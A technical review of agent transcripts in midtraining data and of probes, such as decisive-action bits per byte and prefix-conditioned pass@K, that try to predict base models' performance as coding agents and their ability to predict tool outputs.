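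The largest figure in this group, 300 billion tokens, should be read with the most caution because the data is not all transcripts. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent called AgentFounder on what they describe as agent data and knowledge reasoning. Much of this consists of questions with a plan and a proposed first tool call, and the paper does not break down the total by type.

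Meta midtrained its Code World Model on 5 trillion tokens (*CWM*, 2025). About 30% of these, 1.5 trillion tokens including repeats, were data specific to the project, mainly agent transcripts and records of running Python programs. The agent data consists of 3 million transcripts from 3,150 repositories, but *CWM* does not report a separate token count for it.

### Real and synthetic transcripts

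In these reports, "synthetic" refers to very different kinds of data. A language model wrote the actions in nearly all of the transcripts, so a transcript's usefulness for predicting an environment depends on where its observations came from.

Some recipes use transcripts of agents running real software. For *daVinci-Dev*, an agent running on the model GLM-4.6 worked in containers with real test suites and produced about 74,000 transcripts averaging 42,000 tokens. Meta's agent also worked in containers. A little over half of its tasks were real issues, and the rest were bugs the team had inserted, for example by swapping two variables. Qwen3-Coder-Next's transcripts come from executable environments too.

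These projects treat failed runs differently. *daVinci-Dev* kept the three quarters of its runs that ended with failing tests, but repeated the successful ones three times. Meta did not filter by success because it wanted to teach the model how environments respond. The Qwen team removed failed runs, so the errors its base model saw in these transcripts were mainly ones the agent recovered from, whereas web posts often contain unsolved errors.

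Other transcripts contain no code execution. Yang and colleagues lacked working containers for many repositories, so they disabled the shell and gave the agent tools for opening and searching files. They then turned the real pull request into a series of edits and used each commit message as the agent's reasoning. The file tools returned real file contents, but these transcripts include no output from tests or failed installations.

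*daVinci-Dev* includes 68.6 billion tokens of pull-request data, which it calls "contextually-native trajectories", although no agent produced them. A script arranges the issue, the relevant files and the edits in the order a developer might have encountered them, and a language model adds a summary and clearer commit messages. Counting this data as transcripts would make the total 23 times as large as counting only real agent runs.

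Some of AgentFounder's data consists of recorded agent runs to which a language model has added alternatives to the agent's choice at each step. The training text lists all the options, states which one the agent chose, and continues with the tool's real response. A model can learn from this text which actions were plausible, but the text shows the consequences of only the chosen one. The recorded runs include some that the team had discarded from earlier post-training.

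Recordings of people at work are rare in these recipes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate an agent's environment, is an exception. Its continued pretraining uses public recordings of terminal sessions, as well as open tool-call logs and execution traces from repositories. The team valued this data for its unusual shell workflows and rare errors, but found it noisy and often incomplete. Their main source is still agents running on their own machines.

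### Execution traces

To create its Python data, Meta ran functions on various inputs and recorded the local variables after each line, information that neither web text nor ordinary transcripts provide. Suppose a function starts with `total = 0` and then adds 4 and 7 to it in a loop. Running it normally shows only what it prints or returns. In the trace, each executed line is an action and the resulting variables are the observation, so `total` appears as 0, then 4, then 11. Variables that did not change appear as an ellipsis to save space.

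*CWM* reports over 120 million traced functions, plus smaller sets from programming contests and repositories' own tests. Another 75 million examples describe traces in ordinary English. Training on this data should help a model track state that never appears on screen, which is one difficulty in predicting terminal output. But the traces ignore global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files, so they teach a model much more about how Python computes than about how a shell or a package manager behaves.

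### Which models count as base models?

Developers use "base" for checkpoints from before or after midtraining. Singhal and colleagues use it for the model before midtraining, while *GLM-5* uses it for the model trained on all 28.5 trillion tokens, including midtraining. AgentFounder-30B-Base is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base after training on 300 billion more tokens. Meta appears to have released its midtrained checkpoint as `cwm-pretrain`, although the name suggests a checkpoint from before midtraining.

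| Source | Agent data disclosed | Checkpoint after midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| *CWM* | 3 million transcripts, no token count | public |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | transcripts from six harnesses, no amount | public, as the base version |
| *GLM-5* | synthetic transcripts, no amount | no separate release in the announcement |
| *daVinci-Dev* | 3.1 billion tokens of real runs | release planned |
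| Yang and colleagues | about 10 billion tokens, without shell execution | not public |
| Su, Zhang and colleagues | 300 billion tokens of mixed agent data | named as a base model in the paper |
| Singhal and colleagues | 39.4 billion tokens | plans cover scripts and metadata |

Of the two checkpoints in the table whose release is clear, Meta's is much better documented. Its report gives the number of transcripts, their origin and the treatment of tool outputs, half of which the team masked at random. The Qwen report confirms that transcripts were included but doesn't give the amount. Qwen's released base version is presumably the midtrained one, since the model before midtraining exists separately as Qwen3-Next. Its midtraining mix also includes a small amount of instruction-following data, which makes the distinction between a base model and an assistant even less clear.

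A checkpoint released as "base" in 2026 may therefore have been trained on billions of tokens of agent transcripts, even if its documentation doesn't mention any. If it gives a high probability to `git reflog` after a user reports lost changes, it may have learned this from people's forum answers or from another model's runs, and it is hard to tell which from the prediction. Midtraining lowered the Nemotron model's bits per byte on agents' actions, so a low score on such a checkpoint doesn't show how well a model could predict those actions after training on web text alone.

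The choice of test transcripts matters for the same reason. Because so many training transcripts come from a few models and harnesses, a midtrained checkpoint may predict a new run well only because it was trained on runs in the same style. The Qwen team found that gains from one harness carried over weakly and unevenly to others. Training on SWE-agent transcripts helped somewhat in OpenHands, but training on OpenHands transcripts helped little in SWE-agent. Scoring a model on transcripts of the same tasks from an unfamiliar harness would give some indication of how much its predictions depend on familiar style.

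Scoring a model from before midtraining and its midtrained successor on the same transcripts would isolate the effect of web text more cleanly. Qwen2.5-72B and the planned *daVinci-Dev* checkpoints would suit this comparison because the added data is known. But the difference in scores would also reflect everything else in the midtraining mix, so measuring the effect of the agent runs would require a third checkpoint, midtrained on the pull requests alone.

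## How much probability do base models give to an agent's successful actions?

Yu and colleagues connected six base models to a harness and ran them on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of issues from real repositories. Five models solved none of the issues, and the sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%. The post-trained versions of the six models solve between 38.8% and 80.6%, and Qwen's ranks fourth among them, so a base model's unaided score is a poor guide to how well it can perform after post-training.

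A base model can score zero and still give successful actions some probability. A run takes many valid tool calls, and a model that gets each one right half the time would make twenty valid calls in a row about once in a million runs. Yu and colleagues therefore start the base model near the end of a run that a stronger agent completed, and measure the probability it gives to the action that solved the task.

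### Why small probabilities matter

The theoretical case for this approach comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. They analyse Best-of-N, a method that samples N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their coverage profile compares the model with a target policy, such as an expert who solves the task. It is the probability that a response y from the target satisfies

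p_target(y) / p_model(y) ≥ N

The model is unlikely to produce such responses in about N attempts, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

A model with lower average loss can have lower coverage when each task gets many attempts. Suppose each task has one correct action. Model A gives it a probability of 1/64 on every task, while model B gives it a probability of 1 on nine tasks out of ten and 2⁻⁴⁰ on the tenth. A's average loss is 6 bits and B's is 4. With one attempt per task, B solves 90% of tasks and A solves 1.6%. With 300 attempts, A solves 99% and B still solves only 90%.

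Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The average kept improving, but coverage sometimes got worse. Their proof applies to Best-of-N, but for reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they report only a general belief that some form of coverage is necessary.

### Finding the decisive step

Yu and colleagues collected successful runs by three strong agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) on SWE-bench Verified and two harder benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. They replayed each run in a fresh container, extracted the combined code changes up to a given step and ran the task's tests on them. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass.

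Suppose an agent edits code at steps 6, 9, 14 and 20. If the tests fail after steps 6 and 9 but pass after step 14, step 14 is decisive. The base model reads everything through step 13, including the tool outputs, and the probes test what it would do next.

To limit the number of test runs, the team uses binary search to find the edit that first makes the tests pass. They check the last edit first and discard the agent's run if the tests fail. Otherwise, they repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range. For 40 edits, this takes about six or seven test runs instead of 40. This method assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing. If a later edit breaks the code and another repairs it, the search may land on the repair.

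The decisive action may also be only the last part of a fix. In the example, the agent has already found the bug, and the edits at steps 6 and 9 could contain most of the solution. The probes are therefore a much better measure of whether a base model can finish a fix than of whether it could have planned one.

### Three probes

Decisive-action BPB is the bits per byte of the agent's actual action, scored by teacher forcing.

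Patch choice (Patch MCQ in the paper) shows the model four actions labelled A to D. One is the decisive action, and the other three come from other post-trained models and fail the tests when applied at the same point. The score depends on which letter the model assigns the highest probability. Because models often favour particular letters, the team asks each question four times with the options rotated and averages the probabilities. In the main version, the model writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

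Prefix-conditioned pass@K is the share of prefixes from which the base model succeeds at least once in K attempts. In each attempt, the model takes over at the decisive step and generates up to three steps. An attempt succeeds if its edit passes the task's tests, however much it differs from the original edit.

The table gives results for all ten base models, in percent. The patch-choice column uses DeepSWE questions, on which guessing would score 25%.

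| Base model | Unaided, SWE-bench Verified | Prefix pass@32, SWE-bench Verified | Prefix pass@32, DeepSWE | Patch choice | After post-training, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.6 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 79.0 |
| Hy3-Preview | not run | 76.5 | 26.7 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | not run | 68.4 | 21.7 | 40.5 | 71.3 |
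| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0 | 83.7 | 26.7 | 46.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 63.3 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0 | 58.2 | 14.2 | 41.2 | 60.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | not run | 51.0 | 10.8 | 35.6 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | not run | 48.0 | 10.8 | 34.8 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0 | 35.7 | 2.5 | 28.7 | 38.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model solved no tasks unaided but produced a working edit from 83.7% of the SWE-bench Verified prefixes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the unaided runs had one attempt per task and the prefixes come only from tasks that a strong agent had solved. But more unaided attempts would probably not close the gap. Yu and colleagues say that unaided success typically stays at zero even with a very large number of attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 68.4% with eight attempts from a prefix.

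A prefix helps in at least two ways, by giving the base model many correctly formatted tool calls to imitate and by giving it the results of the investigation. The experiment does not separate these effects. A transcript from an unrelated task would supply the format without the diagnosis, so testing a base model with one would show how much of its failure without a prefix is due to format alone.

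### How improbable is a successful action?

Yu and colleagues also applied identical supervised fine-tuning to three of the base models, using 16.8 billion tokens, which removes differences between developers' post-training methods. The probes here use transcripts from SWE-bench Pro.

| Base model | Decisive-action BPB | Patch choice | Prefix pass@32 | SWE-bench Verified after identical SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
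| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% |

All three probes put the models in the right order, but a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six. With DeepSWE transcripts instead, both BPB and patch choice put one pair of models in the wrong order.

These BPB figures correspond to very small probabilities. A BPB of 0.100 on a 500-byte action means a total surprisal of 50 bits, or about one chance in 10¹⁵ of producing exactly that text. The same action would be 16 times as likely at Qwen's 0.092 and about 24 million times less likely at Nano's 0.149. Yet Nemotron-3-Super found a working edit from over a third of the prefixes in 32 attempts. This is possible because a fix can be written in many ways, with different variable names, comments or shell commands,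 and BPB measures the probability of only one of them.

Low BPB doesn't show that a model can identify a working fix. Yu and colleagues scored each option in patch-choice questions separately and picked the one with the lowest BPB. On DeepSWE questions, this method was right 26.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, whereas showing the model all four options together gave 41.1%. A patch that fails the tests may differ from a working one by a single character, which hardly changes its likelihood. BPB is therefore better seen as a measure of how well a model predicts skilled work in context than of whether it can identify the correct answer.

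On SWE-bench Verified questions, separate scoring did somewhat better, at 36.7%. Memorization could be part of the reason, since the official fixes are public. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce official fixes from memory.

### Ranking ten model families

The main evidence for the probes is how well they predict the order of the ten models after post-training. The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. All three probes in the table use DeepSWE transcripts.

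| Measure on the base model | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified after post-training | Correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1 after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short functions) | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP (writing short functions) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench (next line, using other files) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| Patch choice | 0.867 | 0.796 |
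| Prefix pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Decisive-action BPB | 0.964 | 0.833 |

A correlation of 0.964 is equivalent to a perfect ranking with three pairs of neighbours swapped. HumanEval and MBPP correlate poorly, partly because the models' scores on them are so similar. MBPP scores range only from 67.2 to 86.0, while the post-trained models differ by more than 40 points on SWE-bench Verified. Scoring every step of the transcript instead of only the decisive one lowers the BPB correlation from 0.964 to 0.915.

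The paper tests only ten models and gives no confidence intervals. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at about 0.84 to 0.99 for decisive-action BPB and 0.40 to 0.96 for RepoBench. The probe clearly beats HumanEval, but its lead over RepoBench is less certain. The team also tested its scoring choices, such as using only the decisive step, on the same ten models, which may slightly inflate the final figure.

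### Harness failures and formatting

Prefix-conditioned pass@K depends on a lot of engineering because, even in the middle of a run, base models tend to write prose or invented tool replies instead of tool calls. Yu and colleagues added a line to tell the model that the investigation was over and ask for one edit. Of the outputs that still failed, 79% repeated that line.

The team got better results by inserting the opening characters of the tool call, so that the model's first token was already inside it. On a small test set, this raised the share of outputs that the harness could read from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the repository from 10% to 27%. Asking for a short plan first reduced readable outputs from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more text to continue. With a cap of 512 tokens, 95% of outputs stopped mid-command, and doubling the cap raised readable outputs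 from 68% to 80%.

No other model repairs malformed calls, so the final scores still include formatting failures. A low prefix pass@K can mean that a model doesn't know how to finish a fix or can't express it as a tool call. Qwen's unusual unaided score of 20.2% probably reflects familiarity with agent formats, as Yu and colleagues also suggest. Midtraining on transcripts could supply that familiarity, as it apparently did for the *daVinci-Dev* checkpoint that could act as an agent without SFT.

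The same problem affects BPB, so the score has to exclude tool-call formatting. Suppose an action consists of a 40-byte command inside 60 bytes of braces, quotation marks and field names. Two models each have a surprisal of 8 bits on the command, but one has 5 bits on the wrapper and the other, which was trained on few examples of this format, has 60. Their scores on the full text would be 0.13 and 0.68, although they predict the command equally well. With the wrapper masked, both score 0.20.

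Masking improved the rank correlation for all three transcript sources, most for SWE-bench Verified. The decisive step often comes early in those runs, when the model has seen few examples of the format. Singhal and colleagues report that without masking, formatting dominates the score.

### APTBench and its audit

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, approaches the same problem differently by turning successful transcripts and other records into questions that a base model can answer without a harness. In some, the model chooses the best next plan from a list, and in others it gives the exact next command. For many of the multiple-choice questions, a language model writes the wrong options by introducing errors into the correct one, for example by leaving out or reordering steps in an installation plan.

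Average scores on the software-engineering half range from 22.7% for Llama3.2-3B to 52.6% for Kimi K2. On issue-fixing tasks, no base model gives the agent's exact next command more than 30.3% of the time. The larger GLM-4.5 model scores 0.0% on those questions but has the highest score, 43.2%, on commands for installing software. It can evidently write commands, so the zero is more likely a failure with long prompts or formatting. Qin and colleagues also find that their scores predict agent performance better when they exclude the tasks with the longest prompts.

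Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software-engineering questions and judged 727 (43.2%) invalid because the marked answer was wrong or wasn't the only correct one.

| Question type | Audited | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a bug fix | 232 | 27.2% |
| Choosing the next plan | 243 | 33.3% |
| Choosing a test | 1,060 | 42.5% |
| Handling an installation error | 147 | 90.5% |

In one question, options A and C are the same sentence, but only A counts as correct. Examples like this are clear errors, but the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because the audit was mostly automated and its authors were presenting a rival method.

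Despite these errors, APTBench ranks the ten models well. Its software-engineering average has a rank correlation of 0.879 with the models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training. The web-research half of the benchmark reaches 0.903, even though it does not test software engineering. One component of that half, word overlap with the right answers to factual questions in Chinese, reaches 0.988, higher than decisive-action BPB. The component closest to an agent's actions, giving the exact next command while fixing an issue, reaches only 0.232.

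This is a reason to interpret the high correlations cautiously. The ten models range from 26 billion parameters to a trillion or more, and the stronger ones tend to be better at everything, so any reasonably hard test of general ability may put them in nearly the right order. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports correlations of about 0.9 across model families, for a test in which base models choose between good and deliberately worsened answers to medical, legal and writing tasks. A high correlation across families is useful for choosing which family to build on, but it is weak evidence that a probe measures anything specific to agents.

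### Choosing between versions of one model

Singhal and colleagues tried decisive-action BPB on the harder problem of choosing a midtraining mix. The two papers share eleven authors. Singhal's team scored Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on DeepSWE transcripts at three points in midtraining and compared the results with benchmark scores after identical SFT.

| Midtraining tokens (billions) | Decisive-action BPB | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
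|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| 100 | 0.144 | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| 500 | 0.140 | 64.5% | 62.8% |

BPB and both benchmarks improve together. But the team concluded that BPB and its other base-model measures did not track post-training results closely enough to guide decisions about the recipe, so it relied on short SFT runs instead.

Part of the explanation is that versions of one model differ much less than model families do. Across the ten families, the linear correlation between BPB and later SWE-bench Verified scores is 0.965, but a straight-line prediction would still typically miss by about 3.7 points. That is nearly as large as the entire 3.8-point gain from 500 billion tokens of midtraining, and single runs can vary by one or two points. Some of the prediction error comes from differences between developers' post-training, which would not arise within one recipe. But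 a probe can rank families very well and still be too imprecise to compare recipes.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested this more directly. They trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different objectives and data, fine-tuned them all, and checked how often a measure taken before fine-tuning predicted which model of a pair would do better. Their best single measure, accuracy on search-based questions with five examples in the prompt, was right 70% to 77% of the time. It was close to chance for the 20% of pairs with the most similar results, and right about 90% of the time for the 20% with the largest differences.

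But perplexity, which is cross-entropy on a different scale, was right only 33% to 38% of the time. It got worse as the differences grew, so the size of the gap cannot explain the errors. One plausible cause is that many of the versions had learned to fill in missing passages, which can help fine-tuning without improving ordinary next-token prediction. The models were small and none of the tasks involved agents, but the result shows that loss can mislead when models differ in what they were trained to do.

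Loss is a better predictor when versions of a model differ only in the amount of training. Cursor gave a Qwen model three different amounts of the same code-heavy training, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and found that lower loss predicted higher reward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern on maths problems, where later checkpoints from one pretraining run had a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning and generally a higher pass@k afterwards. The three Nemotron checkpoints in the table above, which also differ only in how long they trained, fit this pattern.

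The difference between families and variants is therefore only part of the answer. Changing the data mix seems harder to judge than adding more of the same data, because a new mix can improve a measure more than it improves the agent. In Singhal and colleagues' results on LoCoDiff, a test of rebuilding a file from its git history, a model trained for 10 billion tokens, half of them commit histories and edits, reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly, while one trained on the full recipe for 500 billion tokens reproduced 26.8%. Choosing by that measure alone would have favoured a mix built around file histories.

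Decisive-action BPB could understate the benefit of adding transcripts to the Nemotron mix. Some of that benefit probably came from familiarity with tool formats, and the metric masks those formats.

Singhal and colleagues don't report BPB for the checkpoints from their recipe experiments, so outsiders can't check how often choosing by BPB would have been wrong. The most informative models to score would be the two midtrained with and without tool outputs in the loss, because their later SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points, too large a gap to be noise.

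Short SFT runs are not a precise guide either. After 33 billion tokens of SFT, the model midtrained without transcripts was one point behind the model with no midtraining on SWE-bench Verified, and after the full 100 billion it was slightly ahead. Both differences are within the noise. But other evidence suggests that a trial run provides information that a base model does not. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which individual problems a new post-training run would improve. For two base models, the new run's gains had correlations of 0.37 and 0.28 with the gains of an existing post-trained checkpoint from another family of runs, with the two sets of gains measured against separate base-model samples. The best signals from the base models themselves had correlations of 0.28 and 0.16.

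## How well can models predict what a tool will return?

Zhang and colleagues used 50,000 terminal transcripts for fine-tuning, and about 45% of the tokens in them are observations. Tests of an agent's actions don't score those tokens.

Several teams have measured how well models predict tool outputs before any training on those outputs. But the models in these studies all appear to be post-trained, even where a paper calls them "base", which usually means the model before the study's own training. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about models that have never had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

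### Likelihood of real terminal output

Shrivastava and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3-32B attempt 271 terminal tasks eight times each, which produced 2,168 transcripts. They used teacher forcing to score the terminal output in those transcripts with smaller models. The smaller models hadn't chosen the commands, so they could not lower their loss by picking ones with predictable output. The table gives their cross-entropy in nats per token, before any further training.

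| Task set | Tasks | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| val100 (similar to the team's training tasks) | 100 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| ITD (an internal development set) | 71 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| TBLite (a public set for small models) | 100 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A cross-entropy of 0.29 nats is a perplexity of e^0.29, or about 1.34, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 75%. The larger model's loss is 14% to 17% lower.

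The paper calls both starting models "base", but the smaller one had probably been trained further after pretraining. Alibaba released the pretrained-only version separately, as Qwen3-8B-Base, and the model in this study wrote reasoning and tool calls well enough to solve 34% of the val100 tasks. A raw base model would be unlikely to do that, since most of the raw base models that Yu and colleagues connected to a harness solved no tasks.

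Even a perplexity as low as 1.34 doesn't show where the errors are, because it is an average over tokens. Suppose `git cherry-pick 650dba4` fails with a merge conflict, and a model gives the first token of the error message a probability of 2%, which is a loss of 3.9 nats. The rest of the message is mostly boilerplate that is easy to predict from its start, say 60 tokens at 0.05 nats each. The average loss over the message is then 0.11 nats, a perplexity of 1.12, although the model assigned failure a very low probability.

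Some of the starting loss also came from patterns a model can easily learn. After training on terminal output, the smaller model's loss on val100 fell from 0.29 to 0.07, so at least three quarters of the original loss was not due to randomness. Part of that reduction may have come from learning the harness's layout rather than how shells behave. The scored models probably also had Qwen3-32B's reasoning in context before each command, which can make the output easier to predict by describing the expected result.

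### Telling one outcome from another

A more direct test is whether a model can match an action to its consequence. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, tested this on 256 unseen cases from ALFWorld, the household text game. Their starting model had a perplexity of 1.81 on the true next observation. They also asked it to pick that observation from eight options, seven of which came from taking other actions in the same state. It chose correctly 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

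With 256 questions, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the model had clearly learned something about the consequences of actions. But it got 72% of the questions wrong, even though it predicted the text fairly well. Observations in ALFWorld follow a few templates, which a model can learn without learning which action leads to which result.

The 28% may still understate how well the model can predict observations. Many ALFWorld observations name the object the player has just handled, so matching words alone should answer some of the questions. With only 1.5 billion parameters, the model may have had trouble with the eight-option format. The paper's table labels it "Base", but it is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

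High losses can also come from tokens that don't matter for the task. Lu and colleagues examined about 37,000 observation tokens from WebShop, a simulated online store. In a sample of 1,000 of the lowest-probability tokens, 81% were surface noise, mainly product identifiers, and only 0.2% carried information that mattered for the task. The analysis used a checkpoint from step 150 of training, but product identifiers would be just as hard for the untrained model to guess.

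A model can have a higher loss than necessary even on random strings. In one example, the checkpoint gave the letters `JR` in the identifier `B07DKGJR74` a probability of 9.4 × 10⁻¹³, a surprisal of 40 bits. Two random letters or digits contain only about 10 bits, so most of the loss came from putting nearly all the probability on other continuations. A better model could have avoided that part of the loss without being able to predict the letters.

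### Writing the output from scratch

A generation test, unlike teacher forcing, makes the model write the whole output itself, so if it guesses wrong about whether a command fails, the rest of the output will be wrong too. Requiring an exact match would be too strict for most outputs, because at a loss of 0.29 nats per token, a model would produce a particular 200-token output only about once in 10²⁵ attempts.

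*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses GPT-5.2 to compare each prediction with the real output. The benchmark has 2,170 steps from real agent runs in seven domains. GPT-5.2 grades each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the paper converts the average to a score from 0 to 100. File contents and computed results have to match exactly if the transcript determines them. The version of a preinstalled program only has to be plausible, and a process ID only has to be in the valid range. Random content therefore lowers this score much less than it raises cross-entropy.

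The table shows results for models that were not trained to simulate environments. MCP is a protocol that connects models to external tools. The last three domains represent screens as text.

| Domain | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Best model without simulator training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool calls | 57.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| Software engineering | 47.6 | 64.4 | 66.3 (GPT-5.4) |
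| Terminal | 46.1 | 55.3 | 59.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Web search | 26.0 | 30.8 | 37.3 (GPT-5.4) |
| Android | 53.2 | 54.9 | 61.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Web browsing | 47.1 | 48.6 | 54.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Desktop operating system | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

These scores are a judge's ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. The Qwen team tried three judges, which ranked the models almost identically, but GPT-5.2 gave the lowest scores. All three rated format and consistency highest and factuality lowest. This resembles the ALFWorld result, where the model was better at producing plausible text than at identifying the right outcome.

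Training on environment outputs raised the smaller Qwen model's average from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal outputs alone raised an internal checkpoint's terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0 and its web search score from 20.2 to 32.0. The team sees this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments respond. But terminal training can hardly teach a model what is on the web, so the search score probably started low partly because of how the model answered rather than what it knew. An untrained model's score in a generation test is therefore better read as a lower bound on its knowledge.

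The two untrained Qwen3.5 models in the table are apparently the post-trained releases, although the team calls them "base checkpoints". The team ran models in thinking mode wherever they supported it, and the two models' names don't end in "Base", unlike the name of the model that Yu and colleagues tested.

### Predicting what a program prints

Predicting a program's output is the oldest of these tests. In CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, a model reads a short Python function and an input and must predict the function's return value. The prompt contains everything needed to work out the answer. But agents run much longer programs, whose output also depends on installed packages, data files and the speed of the machine.

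*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case with 1,700 programs that agents wrote for 17 machine-learning tasks. The models received the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit, and had to predict the full terminal output. Another language model judged whether each prediction matched the real output, and its judgments agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time.

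DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the real output for 41.1% of the programs and Qwen3-Coder-Next for 17.8%. Both are post-trained, and neither had examples to learn from. MLE-World, a version of Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on about 497,000 earlier runs of other programs for the same tasks, matched 77.9%. The table gives the percentage of matching outputs for selected outcomes.

| What happened | Programs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next | MLE-World |
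|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name (`NameError`) | 115 | 84.9 | 57.4 | 96.2 |
| Missing file (`FileNotFoundError`) | 43 | 62.8 | 14.7 | 76.0 |
| Missing key or column (`KeyError`) | 86 | 51.9 | 12.0 | 69.0 |
| Unsuitable value (`ValueError`) | 230 | 41.4 | 2.3 | 67.2 |
| Invalid syntax (`SyntaxError`) | 161 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 90.1 |
| `RuntimeError` | 53 | 15.7 | 0.6 | 58.5 |
| Ran without error | 525 | 35.6 | 30.4 | 86.8 |
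| Timed out or interrupted | 81 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 46.1 |

The prompted models do best on errors that are visible in the code, such as an undefined name, and much worse on errors that depend on the data or on what a library does internally. Syntax errors are also visible in the code, but DeepSeek's output matched for only 34.8% of them. It named the right error type for 66.5%, so it often identified the syntax as invalid but got the message wrong.

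In predicting a program's output, knowing the task can help more than being able to read the program. For programs that reported a validation score, DeepSeek's prediction was within 5% of the score 18.6% of the time. Predicting the median score from earlier runs at the same stage of the same task, without reading the program, was right 55.2% of the time. Copying the output of the most similar earlier program matched the actual output 28.0% of the time, more often than Qwen3-Coder-Next's predictions did.

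This also explains much of the fine-tuned model's lead. Ko and colleagues found that on three tasks absent from its training data, the model matched 53.3% of outputs and DeepSeek matched 42.1%. That is a lead of 11 points, compared with 37 on the familiar tasks.

DeepSeek's result also required a lot of reasoning, with a median response of 12,042 tokens compared with 144 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But a model scored by teacher forcing can't write out its reasoning before it predicts a program's output, so it could assign low probability to correct outputs that it could otherwise work out.

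### Which outputs are predictable?

The differences between these tests make more sense when outputs are sorted by where the information needed to predict them is.

| Kind of output | Example | Where the information is | What a model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoed text | the shell repeating `git reflog` | earlier in the transcript | almost zero loss |
| Error formats | the layout of a Python traceback | training data | low loss once it is clear which error occurred |
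| Deterministic computation | the value a function returns | the code and its inputs | an exact answer, given enough computation |
| Hidden state | the title of a lost commit | the environment, but not the transcript | a plausible guess |
| Live data | today's search results | outside both the transcript and the training data | the right format and a plausible guess |

One tool output can contain several of these categories. In the git example, the shell prompt and the command are echoes, the `HEAD@` numbering is deterministic, and the commit titles are hidden state. Content can also change category during a run, because the model can copy hidden state once the agent has printed it.

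Tool replies echo the agent's call often enough that the Qwen team excludes most tokens in these echoes from its training loss. *Qwen-AgentWorld* counts a reply as an echo if it repeats at least 70% of the words in the call and less than 30% of its own words are new. Only 5% of the tokens in echoes count towards the loss, while all tokens count in replies with mostly new content. The test compares each reply only with the latest call, so if the agent prints a file it wrote ten turns earlier, the contents count as new even though a model could copy every line from that earlier turn.

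Predicting the exact output of a deterministic computation can require more computation than a language model can do, which is a serious restriction. Training a neural network with fixed settings may be deterministic, for example, but no language model can carry out the training internally to predict the final score. In practice, it can predict only a plausible range for the score, which is why past scores are a useful guide.

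When a tool's output depends on hidden state, a model that has only the text can at best give each possible output the right probability, however much computation it uses. Lu and colleagues show an ALFWorld example in which the same action in the same visible situation leads to different observations. Ko and colleagues found identical programs that timed out in one run and finished in another.

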